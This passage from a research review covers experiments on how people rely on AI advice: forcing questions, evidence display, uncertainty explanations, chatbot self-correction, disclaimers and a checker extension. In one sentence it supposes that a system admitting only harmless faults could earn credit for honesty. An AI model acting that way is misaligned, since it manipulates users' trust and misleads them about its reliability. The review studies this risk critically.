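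Asking users questions to prompt their own thinking has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some people answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions before deciding whether to accept the draft, and others answered questions about how the result would change if a step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't make the task feel harder. Yet people rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so choosing by user ratings would have meant choosing the less effective design. In the diabetes study by Chen and colleagues, AI-written questions meant to prompt reflection didn't significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people were in that condition, so the study could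 easily have missed a modest benefit.

People may do better when they can see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. People could open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation.

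| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People used the verdict much more often when it was right, whichever explanation they had. Those given the explanation of uncertainty were slightly less likely to use the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance. Warren and colleagues had expected this explanation to do better than the others.

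The quality of the explanations may be one reason why it didn't. According to one claim, a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged the claim false with 31% certainty, and one of its documents denied that a professor had ever said such a thing. In its explanation, the system first counted this denial as evidence against the claim, then counted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same sentence as support for it. Some readers found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. A model had written them from the passages that affected its certainty, so an explanation can accurately describe what influenced a model and still be a bad argument.

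Both kinds of explanation also led fewer people to open all the evidence. Those who didn't may have learned enough from the explanation, but a reader who stops there relies more on the system's description of its evidence. In other experiments, people who got links to outside sources opened them only 10% to 28% of the time. Here the documents were on the same screen, and Warren and colleagues had told people to treat them as reasonably reliable. The researchers had also hidden where the documents came from, and some people took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy.

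### When the adviser raises the objection

People may read an objection differently when it comes from the system that gave the advice. The objection could seem candid and make them trust the system more, even when its answer is wrong. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested how people react when a chatbot corrects itself. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the claim.

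All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it, and 4.76 when the web page did. They also rated Drew's expertise higher when it corrected itself. One participant wrote that Drew's willingness to check and correct its own statements made it "appear more honest".

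In Sen and Lee's experiment, people rated a chatbot called Drew higher after it corrected itself than after others corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but the experiment can't show that, because every group saw Drew make a mistake and then saw it corrected. The extra trust could also be a problem, because a system that admits only harmless faults might earn the same credit for honesty. The experiment measured people's opinions of Drew, not whether they accepted its next answer.

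A direct test of whether an objection's source matters would attach the same objection to right and wrong answers, present it as either the adviser's own or another system's, and count how often people follow the advice. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, counter-explanations from the assistant itself reduced over-reliance among trusting users, but the researchers didn't compare them with objections from another source.

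Opposing a user's opinion has a different effect from admitting a weakness in one's own answer. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, one that reinforced their view 5.17, and one that opposed it 4.56. Many participants praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning, although it had the lowest trust rating. These results would give a developer who selected replies by user trust a reason to avoid opposing arguments, but no reason to avoid presenting both sides.

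An objection that appears everywhere can become a routine caveat that people ignore. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that disclaimers such as "may be inaccurate or incomplete" can even increase trust, because some readers take them as signs of honesty. The evidence for this is weak, since it consists of written comments from a study of 52 people. Participants trusted information about AI, which came with this disclaimer, slightly less than financial or medical information. Making a disclaimer more prominent had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. Those ratings are unreliable, however, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for one in bold type.

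More specific warnings might hold people's attention better. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that checks each chatbot reply for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and invented facts. By default, a model from a different company does the checking. A small label under the reply shows whether the checker found a problem, and users can click it to read what the problem is and see the relevant passage.

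In a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they were more aware of possible harms, and most found the tool clear and not very disruptive. One wrote that they had learned chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But Elangovan and colleagues found that greater awareness didn't necessarily discernibly change how people used chatbots.
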